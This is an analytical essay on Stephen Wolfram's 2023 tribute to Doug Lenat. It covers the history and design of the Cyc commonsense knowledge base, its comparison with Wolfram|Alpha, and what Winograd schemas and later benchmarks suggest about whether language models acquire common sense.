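# Stephen Wolfram's 2023 Essay on Doug Lenat and the Cyc Project

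## What was Cyc, and how did it reason?

On 5 September 2023 the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram published *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, an essay about the computer scientist Doug Lenat, who had died five days earlier. Lenat had spent almost forty years building Cyc, a computer system that stores common sense as logical statements and reasons from them. Common sense here means what nearly everyone knows about everyday life but rarely says, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Cyc is an example of symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules that people can read.

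Wolfram had spent the same decades on a related project. He created Mathematica, a system for mathematical computation, and later Wolfram|Alpha, which answers questions by computing from curated data and algorithms. His essay follows the two men from their first meeting in the early 1980s, through years of unfruitful talk about linking their systems, to the arrival of large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text from huge amounts of it. Wolfram admired Cyc as an experiment but thought logic was too narrow a foundation for it. He never got to use it, although Lenat promised him access several times.

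Lenat's own papers are better sources on Cyc's inner workings, especially one that he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finished a month before Lenat's death. They have the detail that Wolfram lacked, but they are Lenat's account of his own system.

### The programs before Cyc

Lenat made his name with AM, the "Automated Mathematician", which he built for his doctorate at Stanford. The program proposed mathematical ideas but did not try to prove them (Lenat 1976, *AM*). Lenat gave it 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for properties such as its definition, examples and worth, and most of the slots started out blank. He also gave it about 250 heuristics, or plausible rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, chose the task with the best reasons, and tried to fill in a blank slot.

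One of AM's heuristics was to try a weaker condition when almost nothing satisfied the original one. AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it loosened equality to "has the same length as", a crude forerunner of the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to look more closely at the inputs that gave extreme outputs, for functions whose outputs could be ordered. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, with the lists ordered by length, this heuristic picks out the primes, which have the shortest lists. AM went on to conjecture that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. Mathematicians already knew all of this, and Lenat acknowledged that AM found nothing new to mankind purely on its own.

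When Lenat told Wolfram that his program AM had discovered nontrivial theorems, Wolfram asked which theorems, what had gone in and what had come out. The answers didn't convince him. He had reason to be wary, since around the same time a leading university group had told him about its system for translating stories from Spanish into English, and after some questioning he learned that it translated only one particular story. Years later he judged AM more favorably. A computer can generate true theorems forever, and he thought Lenat might have been pursuing the real question of which ones human mathematicians will find interesting.

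Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, used the program to illustrate AI researchers' bad habit of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating what theory they contained. They argued that AM's techniques were obscure and so gave later researchers nothing stable to build on. Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, began on the next page of the same journal. It said that AM stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

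Lenat tried to fix that with a successor program, EURISKO, which searched for heuristics as well as concepts. This was much harder than he had expected, and he learned from the difficulty why AM had worked. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small mechanical change to one of them often produced another sensible mathematical idea. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced rubbish. Lenat therefore designed a new language, described in *EURISKO*, that spread each heuristic over dozens of small labelled slots, where small changes were usually meaningful. He reported results in eight domains, including the design of naval fleets and three-dimensional chips. He had also hoped that EURISKO could usefully rewrite its own control code, but every attempt ended in bugs.

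Lenat's explanation then changed again. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, concluded that the real limit on both programs was the need for "a massive fraction of consensus reality" inside the machine from the start. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations (too few heuristics, the wrong representation, too little knowledge) and noted that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He guessed that AM's operations for making new concepts happened to generate a lot of interesting mathematics, and pointed to a student at Carnegie Mellon whose operators had rediscovered many of the same concepts by brute force. If Dietterich was right, AM's history is weak evidence that machines need common sense.

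### Why start from common sense?

Besides AM, the case for Cyc rested on the limits of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules within a narrow field. According to Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, these programs often performed impressively inside their field but broke down just outside it, and extending them took a great deal of labour. People who meet something unexpected fall back on general knowledge, or on an analogy with a quite different subject (a doctor might treat an infection as an enemy to contain). A large store of general knowledge should therefore make programs less brittle. It should also make them easier to extend, because someone adding a fact could copy and edit a similar one already there.

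Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a machine couldn't start by getting common sense from reading, because it needs common sense to read. His example was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", compared with the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". "They" refers to the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, but nothing in the grammar marks the difference. His solution was to write the first million or so statements by hand and let reading and learning take over from the mid-1990s.

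Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984, "knowing we had little chance of success", as he later put it. They worked at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, meant to counter Japan's heavily funded Fifth Generation computer project. Wolfram recalls that Lenat had the money there to hire scores of people for what everyone expected to be a few thousand person-years of work.

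### Finding a fact and writing it down

Common knowledge is not listed anywhere, so Cyc's staff had to search for it. Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's "ontologists", who wrote the knowledge, took random pieces of text and looked for places where the author had rightly trusted the reader to resolve an ambiguity. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers understand without noticing that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A program can do this only if it has been given the facts that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns do not have heads.

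The ontologist then tried to make each of these pieces of knowledge as general as possible while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads". The ontologist also added related statements: a thing with a head has only one, two horses never share a head, a horse keeps the same head all its life, and the head joins the body at the top of the neck and faces forward. A software tool helped the ontologist generalise, for example from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalising further would have produced a false statement, because different objects often share a price or a country of origin.

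Finally the ontologist wrote the statement in CycL, Cyc's formal logical language. The project had first used a simpler system of records and slots, much like AM's. That system suited statements such as "Fido is a dog" but was awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about beliefs or other statements. It also had trouble with "every" and "some". For example, every Swede has a king and a mother, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. In logic, the order of the quantifiers marks this difference ("there is a king such that, for every Swede..." against "for every Swede there is a mother such that..."). By the late 1980s CycL could express such distinctions, along with the kinds of nested beliefs and hopes found in newspaper stories.

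### One inference, step by step

The inference engine of a symbolic system is the part that derives conclusions from stored statements. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

In logic, the situation has three variables: a person *p*, a daughter *d* and an event *e*. The person sees the event, the event is an act of walking, and the daughter performs it. A further clause states that no earlier event exists in which *d* walked, which is what makes this a first step. The question becomes a statement to test, expressionDuring(*p*, *e*, Smiling). Six commonsense rules connect the two:

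- People love their children.
- It makes you happy to find out that someone you love has achieved something significant.
- You smile when something makes you happy.
- A person's first step is a significant achievement.
- If you see an event, you know who is acting and what they are doing.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.

Each of these has a formal version. The rule about love is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

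or in words: for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y.

The engine first assumes the opposite of the conclusion to be proved, that *p* is not smiling. It then repeatedly takes two statements, matches up their variables and derives a new one. For example, it combines the rules that daughters are children and that people love their children to get "people love their daughters". Combining that with the situation gives "*p* loves *d*". Lenat and Marcus leave out the remaining half-dozen steps, but they can be inferred from the rules. Because *p* saw the event, *p* knows that *d* walked. This was a significant achievement because *d* had never walked before. Since *p* loves *d*, the achievement makes *p* happy, and happy people smile. The conclusion that *p* is smiling contradicts the initial assumption. The situation and the rules are taken as given, so the assumption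 must be false, and the answer is yes.

In their English versions, one rule refers to knowing and another to finding out. A human reader connects the two automatically, but the formal versions would need either a shared term or an extra rule to connect them.

Cyc could explain a conclusion by printing its record of the reasoning steps in stilted but readable English, along with the source of every rule it had used.

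Lenat and Marcus rightly put "theorem proving" in quotation marks when they describe this process. The reasoning is valid, but the premises are only usually true, since some parents do not love their children and some happy people do not smile. The result is a strong argument that *p* is smiling, rather than a proof. The argument gets weaker as the chain gets longer. If ten independent rules each hold 95 per cent of the time, all ten hold together only about 60 per cent of the time.

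### Defaults and contexts

Almost everything in Cyc is a default rule, which the system treats as true unless there is a recorded exception. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, teachers mostly sit, gym teachers do not, but a particular gym teacher recovering from an injury may sit.

At first Cyc's builders attached a number to each assertion to express how certain it was. Lenat explains that nobody knows whether the chance of being able to see another person's nose is 0.99982 or something slightly different, and that builders of expert systems had begun adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places just to make one rule take precedence over another. The scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. So the team dropped the numbers, except where real statistics existed, and wrote statements such as "A is less likely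 than B" instead.

Cyc answered a question by collecting the arguments for and against each possible answer, then choosing among them using further rules, such as favoring the more specific argument. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc would have an argument for each language and would choose Basque, because the argument based on living in Vitoria is more specific.

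Many apparent contradictions come from a change of setting. For example, you can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc handled this with microtheories, named contexts within which a set of statements holds. Jedi could exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one without causing a contradiction. A microtheory also states its background assumptions once, so that the hundreds of statements about 2023 do not each have to begin "In the year 2023". To carry a statement from one microtheory to another, the system had to include any assumptions the two did not share. When a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, a tool alerted the ontologist, who usually resolved the conflict by working out which context each belonged in. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named contexts at about 10,000 in 2023.

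Well-chosen defaults kept the work manageable. For example, Cyc might need to establish that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Listing all such pairs of individuals would take more than 10²⁰ facts. Rules like "no moose is a mouse" would reduce that number, but 10,000 common kinds of living thing would still require around a hundred million rules, or half that if each pair counts once. Instead, the ontologists connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule to assume that any two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Lenat had used the same method for occupations, where a thousand links such as "surgeons are doctors", plus one general rule, replaced something like a million rules of the form "surgeons are rarely masons".

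This is also why the number of statements in Cyc understates how many questions it could answer. For example, it could infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had without anyone having entered that fact.

### Getting an answer in time

The more a logical language can express, the slower general reasoning in it becomes. Most builders of symbolic systems use a less expressive language to gain speed. Lenat refused, and his team spent some years looking for a fast, general reasoning method for the full language. Lenat and Marcus call this search a trap because such a method probably does not exist.

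To reason faster, Cyc separates what it knows from how it reasons. Every assertion has a clean version in CycL, but Cyc may also keep other versions of the same knowledge in whatever form suits a fast special-purpose reasoner, which Cyc's builders call a heuristic-level module. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover using the CycL statements would have to follow a chain of dozens of links, from Austin to Texas and onwards. One module works out every such chain in advance and stores the results, so it needs only a single look-up. Another solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, a narrower one applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

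For each problem, Cyc in effect chooses among all its modules and runs the most efficient one that can make progress. It repeats this on what remains of the problem until it has an answer or uses up its allotted time. When Cyc got right answers too slowly in a new field, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how they reached the answer with less work. The expert's shortcut often became a new module.

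Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which it used as a last resort after the modules. Lenat writes in a footnote that his team noticed the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

The example of the first step shows the logical form of an argument in Cyc, but by 2023 Cyc had no general prover to work through it, and a question that no module could handle got no answer. Lenat had accepted this limit in principle in 1995, when he wrote that Cyc gave up "completeness of inference", the guarantee of finding everything that follows from what the system holds. People still wrote Cyc's knowledge in logic, but by then special algorithms, some of them ordinary mathematics, did much of the reasoning. This makes Cyc a less pure test of logic than its admirers or critics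 tend to assume.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long in seconds, but they offer no benchmark. They also concede that it was often too slow for conversation and that its knowledge, though broad, was often insufficient.

### Size and cost

In 1995 Lenat counted about a million hand-written axioms and 100,000 concepts, which had taken 100 person-years of work. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years, which fits their description of a team of about fifty working for four decades. Larger teams had mostly got less done in total. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary for the project, gives 30 million rules, the same 2,000 person-years and a cost of 200 million dollars. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Liu calls the same 30 million "assertions", so the labels are imprecise. The cost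 works out at about 100,000 dollars per person-year, which is believable for skilled staff, but Lenat and Marcus give no figure to compare it with.

The labour stayed within the few thousand person-years that Wolfram remembers as the original expectation, but the work took longer than the decade Lenat and his co-authors had planned in 1985 for building the knowledge base. Output per person rose less than the totals suggest, from 10,000 axioms a year (a million in a person-century) to 15,000 (30 million in 2,000 person-years). These are round figures, and one general rule can be worth many narrow ones, but a rise of about half is small for the period in which Lenat had expected automatic reading and learning to take over from manual entry.

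## What did Wolfram think Cyc achieved and missed, compared with Wolfram|Alpha?

Wolfram writes that he wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that an intelligent program needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Lenat made that argument in a 1984 *Scientific American* special issue on software, in an article printed back to back with one by Wolfram. Wolfram also calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and admires Lenat for keeping it going so long. But he objects to the form the knowledge took. He thinks the experiment showed, if nothing else, that representing the world usefully takes more than logic alone.

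Wolfram makes this case mostly by comparing Cyc with Wolfram|Alpha. In spring 2009, shortly before its release, he emailed Lenat about it and then had a long call with him and senior staff at Cycorp, the company Lenat had set up to continue Cyc after MCC. Lenat told him that Cycorp had been trying to do something like this for years and Wolfram had succeeded. Wolfram respected him for not quibbling that Wolfram|Alpha wasn't AI.

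### Equations, algorithms and tables

Wolfram told Lenat that Cyc reasoned the way people had to in the Middle Ages. To work out how a machine behaves, Cyc would have to follow it part by part, reasoning that pushing one part down lifts another, which makes a third roll. Wolfram said that Wolfram|Alpha "cheated" by using the science and mathematics invented since then to turn the problem into equations and solve them. With a seesaw, for example, part-by-part reasoning shows that pushing one end down raises the other, but the law of the lever also gives the force needed. The seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is equal on both sides, so a 20-kilogram child sitting two metres out balances a 40-kilogram child sitting one metre out.

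Wolfram also objected to logic as a foundation. He sees it as one formal system for describing certain kinds of things, and thinks computation is the truly general idea. His own software rests on symbolic expressions and rules for transforming them, and an expression can represent an image, a formula or a series of measurements as easily as a statement. He calls this a computational language because it can both represent things in the world precisely and compute with them. Cyc might contain the statement that Mars is a planet in the Solar System, whereas Wolfram|Alpha had an algorithm for computing how Mars moves.

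The two teams also collected different things. Lenat's staff wrote down bits of common sense about animals, while Wolfram wanted systematic tables of the properties of millions of species. *Wolfram|Alpha Is Coming!* (Wolfram, 2009) gives the system's scale as trillions of pieces of curated data and millions of lines of algorithms. *The Story of the Making of Wolfram|Alpha* (Wolfram, 2010) describes about five years of work, building on 25 years of earlier development, to make all the world's systematic knowledge computable.

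When he met Wolfram, Lenat tended to play down common sense and talk instead about defence, intelligence analysis and healthcare. He would describe knowledge that his staff had put into Cyc, and Wolfram would have to tell him that Wolfram|Alpha already had systematic data and algorithms for it. Wolfram felt bad about this, and compares Lenat to someone planting crops one by one when a giant industrial machine comes through.

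### Lenat's review of Wolfram|Alpha

Some people were already asking whether Wolfram|Alpha was "Cyc 2.0". A commenter on The Noisy Channel's *Wolfram Alpha First Hand Impressions* (2009) answered by linking to Lenat's review, a Semantic Universe blog post titled "I was positively impressed with Wolfram Alpha".

Lenat praised Wolfram|Alpha in a passage quoted in infoproc's *WolframAlpha* (2009), writing that it covered a large portion of what an average person might want to ask in a day. Typing "gdp France / Germany" produced a graph of the ratio between the two economies over about 30 years. He described its inference engine as "a large number of individually hand-engineered scripts" that drew on curated data. But it had no ontology, an organised account of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. It held nothing about GDP except the equations in which GDP appeared.

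Pasin (2009), in *A Sneak Preview of Wolfram Alpha*, quotes the part of the review that deals with failures. Some questions fell outside the data, such as which animals have fingers or when summer starts in Sydney. Others needed the system to combine facts that it could already look up separately. Lenat's example was "How old was Obama when Mitterrand was elected president of France?" Wolfram|Alpha had information about both men, including the date Mitterrand took office, but it didn't make the plan of subtracting one date from another. (Obama was 19.)

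His other example needs more than subtraction. Suppose the system holds two facts about an attack: exactly 17 people died, and 17 American soldiers died. A user then asks for attacks with no civilian casualties, meaning deaths. The 17 soldiers are among the 17 people who died, so everyone who died was a soldier. Soldiers are not civilians, so no civilians died. Wolfram|Alpha did not return the attack. The counting is trivial for a computer, but someone must first tell it that soldiers are people and not civilians.

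Lenat also found that Wolfram|Alpha couldn't parse "How fast does hair grow?", even though it had the information. If he typed in a speed such as 10 centimetres a year, it listed things that happen at about that speed, including melting glaciers, shifting tectonic plates and growing hair.

Other early reviewers had similar trouble. Bergstein (2009), in *Flaws in Web's much-touted WolframAlpha*, judged the system easy to stump, though rich in data. The reviewer in InformationWeek's *WolframAlpha* typed in 42 queries before getting a single answer, and then repeated Lenat's example of the 17 deaths. The reviewer worried more that a term had meaning only within the equations of its own subject, so the system could return a completely wrong answer without warning. The reviewer gives no example of this and admits to not having investigated thoroughly, but the worry is reasonable. An ontology with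 the rule that people die after they are born could flag swapped birth and death dates in any table. Without one, somebody has to build that check into each table separately.

Wolfram's company later fixed at least one of these problems. Wolfram|Alpha's *Examples for People* includes computing film stars' ages when their most famous films came out, which is the same calculation as Obama's age at Mitterrand's election. The fix didn't require a general theory of common sense, but it also doesn't address the example of the 17 deaths or Lenat's broader complaint about combining facts.

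### Mary's marbles

Wolfram also concedes that Wolfram|Alpha, which could solve almost any problem given as equations, "didn't stand a chance" with a word problem in which Mary has 7 marbles, 3 fall down a drain, and the question is how many she has now. This concession weakens his argument more than anything in Lenat's review does.

The answer is 7 − 3 = 4. The question never mentions losing anything, so to see that it calls for subtraction, a reader has to know that marbles that fall down a drain are usually gone for good. If the three marbles fell on the carpet instead, Mary would still have seven. Wolfram's team later wrote simple language templates for problems of this kind, but a template that treats "fall" as "subtract" would give the wrong answer in the carpet case.

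Wolfram saw math word problems as an obvious use for Cyc. Cyc would use common sense to turn the story into a calculation, which Wolfram|Alpha would then do. He reminded Lenat of the idea many times, but they never tried it.

The marbles also weaken Wolfram's contrast between scraps and tables. His team worked in fields where other people had already gathered the data, as biologists had for species, but nobody had done the same for common sense. Lenat (1995) gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He pointed out that such facts are unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

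### How much of the difference was logic?

Wolfram overstates the contrast between Cyc and Wolfram|Alpha over equations. Cyc's modules for solving equations already did computation in Wolfram's sense, and nothing in Cyc's design ruled out adding a module to calculate the orbit of Mars.

Lenat's description of Wolfram|Alpha as a large number of hand-engineered scripts would also fit Cyc's own modules. Pasin took Lenat's review to mean that Wolfram|Alpha was not AI, and wondered whether its symbolic reasoning was really so different from Cyc's. By 2019 Wolfram was more willing to claim the AI label, and in *Wolfram|Alpha at 10* he credited the system with achieving some of the long-term aspirations of artificial intelligence.

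Calling logic the narrower system also has a theoretical problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the workings of any computing machine can be written as statements in first-order logic, from which the machine's behavior follows. CycL could express more than first-order logic, so in principle it could describe any calculation that Wolfram's software performs, including that of Mars's orbit.

Deriving a planet's position from axioms, one arithmetical step at a time, would be hopeless in practice because it would take vastly longer than running a numerical algorithm. Lenat's team had learned much the same lesson when their general theorem prover failed. So Wolfram is right that nobody should compute orbits by chaining logical statements together, but by then Lenat wasn't proposing to do that.

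Cyc and Wolfram|Alpha still differ in principle, because every piece of knowledge in Cyc had a version in logic, and the modules were there to reason from it faster. In Wolfram's design, an algorithm can itself be the knowledge, so nobody has to write the orbit of Mars as a set of statements. This is a great advantage where a good algorithm exists. Cyc's approach is useful for a fact like "soldiers are not civilians", which might matter in a question about casualties, pensions or the laws of war and doesn't naturally belong in any single algorithm.

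Most of what Wolfram|Alpha had and Cyc lacked was therefore data and engineering, in subjects that people had already made systematic. People who worked on Cyc disagreed about how much logic mattered to it. Liu quotes anonymous former employees who thought that much of Cyc's output on real projects came from hand-crafted algorithms, some of them written late at night to get a demonstration working. If they are right, Cyc was more like Wolfram|Alpha than either founder said. Another anonymous writer, on Hacker News, spent two summers at Cycorp, one of them entering facts by hand. Seeing how Cyc did on real-world problems convinced this writer that formal logic is a poor model of human thought. This firsthand account supports Wolfram's view.

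### Judging a system he never used

Wolfram says he had not used Cyc. Lenat could try Wolfram|Alpha whenever he liked, and he promised Wolfram several times the API keys that would let Wolfram's software query Cyc, but they never arrived. Eventually Lenat admitted he was worried Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". Computer scientists had long joked that the unit of bogosity was the lenat, and that it was too large for everyday use. Wolfram wrote back in 2014 that he wanted to find the good in Cyc, not criticise its flaws.

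The next year Lenat showed Wolfram a mathematics game with 3D spacecraft. Wolfram kept asking to see the AI, and Lenat eventually said that the game didn't use Cyc. Liu describes what is probably the same game, MathCraft, in which pupils correct a computer character's mistakes. Liu reports that it used a small fragment of Cyc to model what the pupil and the character each knew. Wolfram says there was later a "strange attempt" to sell his company Cyc's technology, and he thinks the two teams had no contact after that.

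Cycorp made parts of Cyc available to outsiders, though Wolfram's essay doesn't mention these releases. According to Liu, Cycorp released OpenCyc in 2001 and stopped distributing it in early 2017, so it was available for about eight years after Wolfram|Alpha came out. OpenCyc was mainly a subset of the knowledge base, with most of the general concepts and some of the more specific ones. ResearchCyc contained more but was for research use only, and Cycorp withdrew it in 2019.

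Neither would have been a fair test of the full system, but either might have let Wolfram's staff see how Cyc's knowledge fitted together, though it would have taken them a while. Liu quotes a 2010 usability study of ResearchCyc by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who found that even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a statement.

Wolfram claims that Cyc demonstrated something about logic, but his essay doesn't include any question that Cyc got wrong. If Cyc fell short, the cause might have been logic, too little knowledge, slow reasoning or a system that outsiders found too hard to use. Dietterich had similarly complained that nobody had tested Lenat's explanations for why AM stalled. Wolfram|Alpha is good evidence that computing from tables answers many questions well, but poor evidence about whether logic could have handled Mary's marbles,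 since Wolfram|Alpha couldn't handle them either.

### Liu's history and Cyc's defenders

Liu's 2025 history is based on a much wider search of four decades of papers, talks, press reports and archived web pages. Liu found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark, and Cycorp didn't reply when Liu wrote to ask whether it had run any standard tests. Liu also found only four published examples of Cycorp translating an English sentence into CycL, all easy, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." This is a serious gap because the plan had been for Cyc to learn by reading.

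Liu found many customers but only two applications that anyone had described in detail. One was a terrorism database with more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. The other was at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart) as a typical query. Cyc was supposed to find the patients and explain its reasoning for choosing them. Liu explains that the user typed a question, then built a formal query by choosing from logical fragments that Cyc suggested. A 2012 report shows Cyc as one part of a larger system, passing its queries to a database of 120 million simple facts. Liu concludes that companies like Oracle and IBM sell much the same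 service, and that nothing shows Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage.

However, Liu reports that Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that Cyc already had 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's queries. This is the kind of reuse Lenat had promised in 1985. But the 95 per cent figure is his own, and a count of assertions doesn't show how important they were to the answers. Many could have been as basic as "patients are people", which an ordinary database doesn't need.

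Marcus defends Cyc in a tribute written just after Lenat's death. He calls it "neither a success nor a failure" and points out that very few AI companies have stayed in business for 40 years. The project was nearly that old, but Cycorp dates only from 1995. He also quotes Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, who says Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods can scale to capture significant portions of common sense. Forbus adds that billion-fact knowledge bases are now common in industry, but that Cyc can still express more of the range of human thought than any of them. Muktha Ananda, a director at Google, told Marcus that Cyc had inspired her to go into knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items.

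Forbus is the most useful of these sources because his group had used Cyc's representations in its own research for decades, an exception to Liu's finding that AI researchers outside Cycorp barely used Cyc. But he gives no measure of how much common sense Cyc captured, and Ananda describes Cyc's influence rather than how well it worked.

Marcus had been much harsher about the evidence in the past. In a 2015 article that Liu quotes, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that Cyc's makers had published no systematic evaluation of it and very few specific examples of its commonsense reasoning. Marcus doesn't answer that complaint in his tribute and mainly defends the goal. He thinks Lenat "picked the critical mountain" and that somebody still has to cross it, by a different path. He and Liu don't differ much on Cyc's record.

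Liu and Wolfram disagree more than they seem to. Wolfram thinks Cyc needed something richer than logic, while Liu suspects that much of what people say can't be translated into a formal symbolic language like CycL. If Liu is right, Wolfram's computational language has the same problem, because it is also a formal language that somebody has to translate English into. More computation would help with the Mars example, but somebody would still have to turn the example of Mary's marbles into a sum.

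## Do language models show that common sense needs no hand-written logic?

Wolfram argues that large language models get their common sense without anything like Cyc's foundation. They often seem to use logic, although nobody built any into them. He is "pretty sure" that they discovered it much as Aristotle did, by finding patterns in many examples of what people say. They picked up common sense in the same way, and he suspects they could now generate a great many of the statements that Lenat's staff wrote by hand. He concludes that common sense probably doesn't need deep "structured logic".

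Wolfram concedes that a language model may be immensely less efficient than a symbolic system, and perhaps less reliable. He also concedes that researchers may one day find mechanisms inside the models that look a bit like Cyc and its use of logic. This second possibility is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. If the models did resemble Cyc inside, common sense would need structured logic after all, and only writing it by hand would have been unnecessary.

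### Blue fishes and inquisitive electrons

Wolfram (2023) had explained the idea that February in *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* His example of logic is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises: "All fishes are blue. This is not blue, so it's not a fish." The first premise is false, but the conclusion follows from the premises because the pattern "All X are Y. This is not Y, so it's not an X" works whatever X and Y are. If enough people argue this way in print, a system trained to continue text could pick up the pattern without being given a rule of logic.

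Wolfram thinks logic is a small part of something larger, which he calls a semantic grammar. Ordinary grammar allows "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", because every noun, verb and adjective is in a proper place. A semantic grammar would rule it out by using finer categories than noun and verb. One rule might be that "objects", things that stay the same thing wherever they are, can "move". Wolfram believes ChatGPT acquired many such rules in training and holds them implicitly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He expects people could eventually write them out.

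He had little direct evidence for this. He pictured a text as a path through a space in which words with similar meanings lie close together, and looked for "semantic laws of motion" that the path might obey. He plotted some paths and admitted that they looked like a mess, though he thought he might have been looking at the wrong variables.

A semantic grammar would also establish only that a sentence makes sense. Wolfram points out that it would accept "The elephant traveled to the Moon." To work out what can happen, he says, somebody would have to add rules, for example that an object that moves from A to B and then B to C has moved from A to C. Lenat's ontologists spent their careers writing rules of this kind.

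### Trophies and suitcases

Lenat's 1995 example of the police and the demonstrators closely resembles a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, later proposed using such pairs, now called Winograd schemas, to test machine understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test. Its most famous sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Readers get this right because they know that an object must be smaller than its container.

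The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick like always picking the nearer noun would be right only half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word association could solve. For example, they would have rejected a sentence in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. On the tenth anniversary of Wolfram|Alpha, in 2019, Lenat wrote to Wolfram offering to team up on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park". Wolfram didn't know what a Winograd sentence pair was and thought it sounded like a challenge from a long-past age of AI, but AI researchers were about to solve it. Kocijan and colleagues date the first big jump to May 2019, when the top score reached 72.5 per cent, and by November another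 group had reached 90.1 per cent. The systems that passed 90 per cent were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on problems of this kind. Cyc may have been able to do as well, but Liu found no published score for it.

Later models didn't need the extra training. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed the flawed questions from a set of 200 Winograd sentences and gave models the remaining 195 without worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three wrong and OpenAI's o1 got five wrong. But most of the models they tried failed on a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but the models chose the pen. Pens are usually full of ink, so this looks like the sort of word association that the test's designers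 had tried to keep out.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the test's creators and Lenat's co-author Gary Marcus, conclude that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show that a system has common sense. Some of them had promoted the test as a measure of understanding, but the objection was raised before language models solved it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the group, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. The sentences had also been on the web for years, so later models may have been trained on them.

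Even so, the result weakens Lenat's argument that a machine needs common sense before it can learn by reading. The language models started with none and learned mostly from text. People rarely write that a trophy must be smaller than the suitcase that holds it, but the models could apparently learn this from the many sentences that only make sense if it is true.

### Tests of common sense since 2023

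Lenat and Marcus listed some chatbot mistakes that no person would make. ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. These examples come from single questions to 2023 chatbots and are now of historical interest.

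SimpleBench is a better measure of what has changed since. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. The project's page, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at 17.8 per cent. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 per cent, still below the human average of 83.7. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard on 8 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, both above the human average.

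The human average comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With only 225 answers, its margin of error is about five percentage points, so the best models were roughly level with people on this test.

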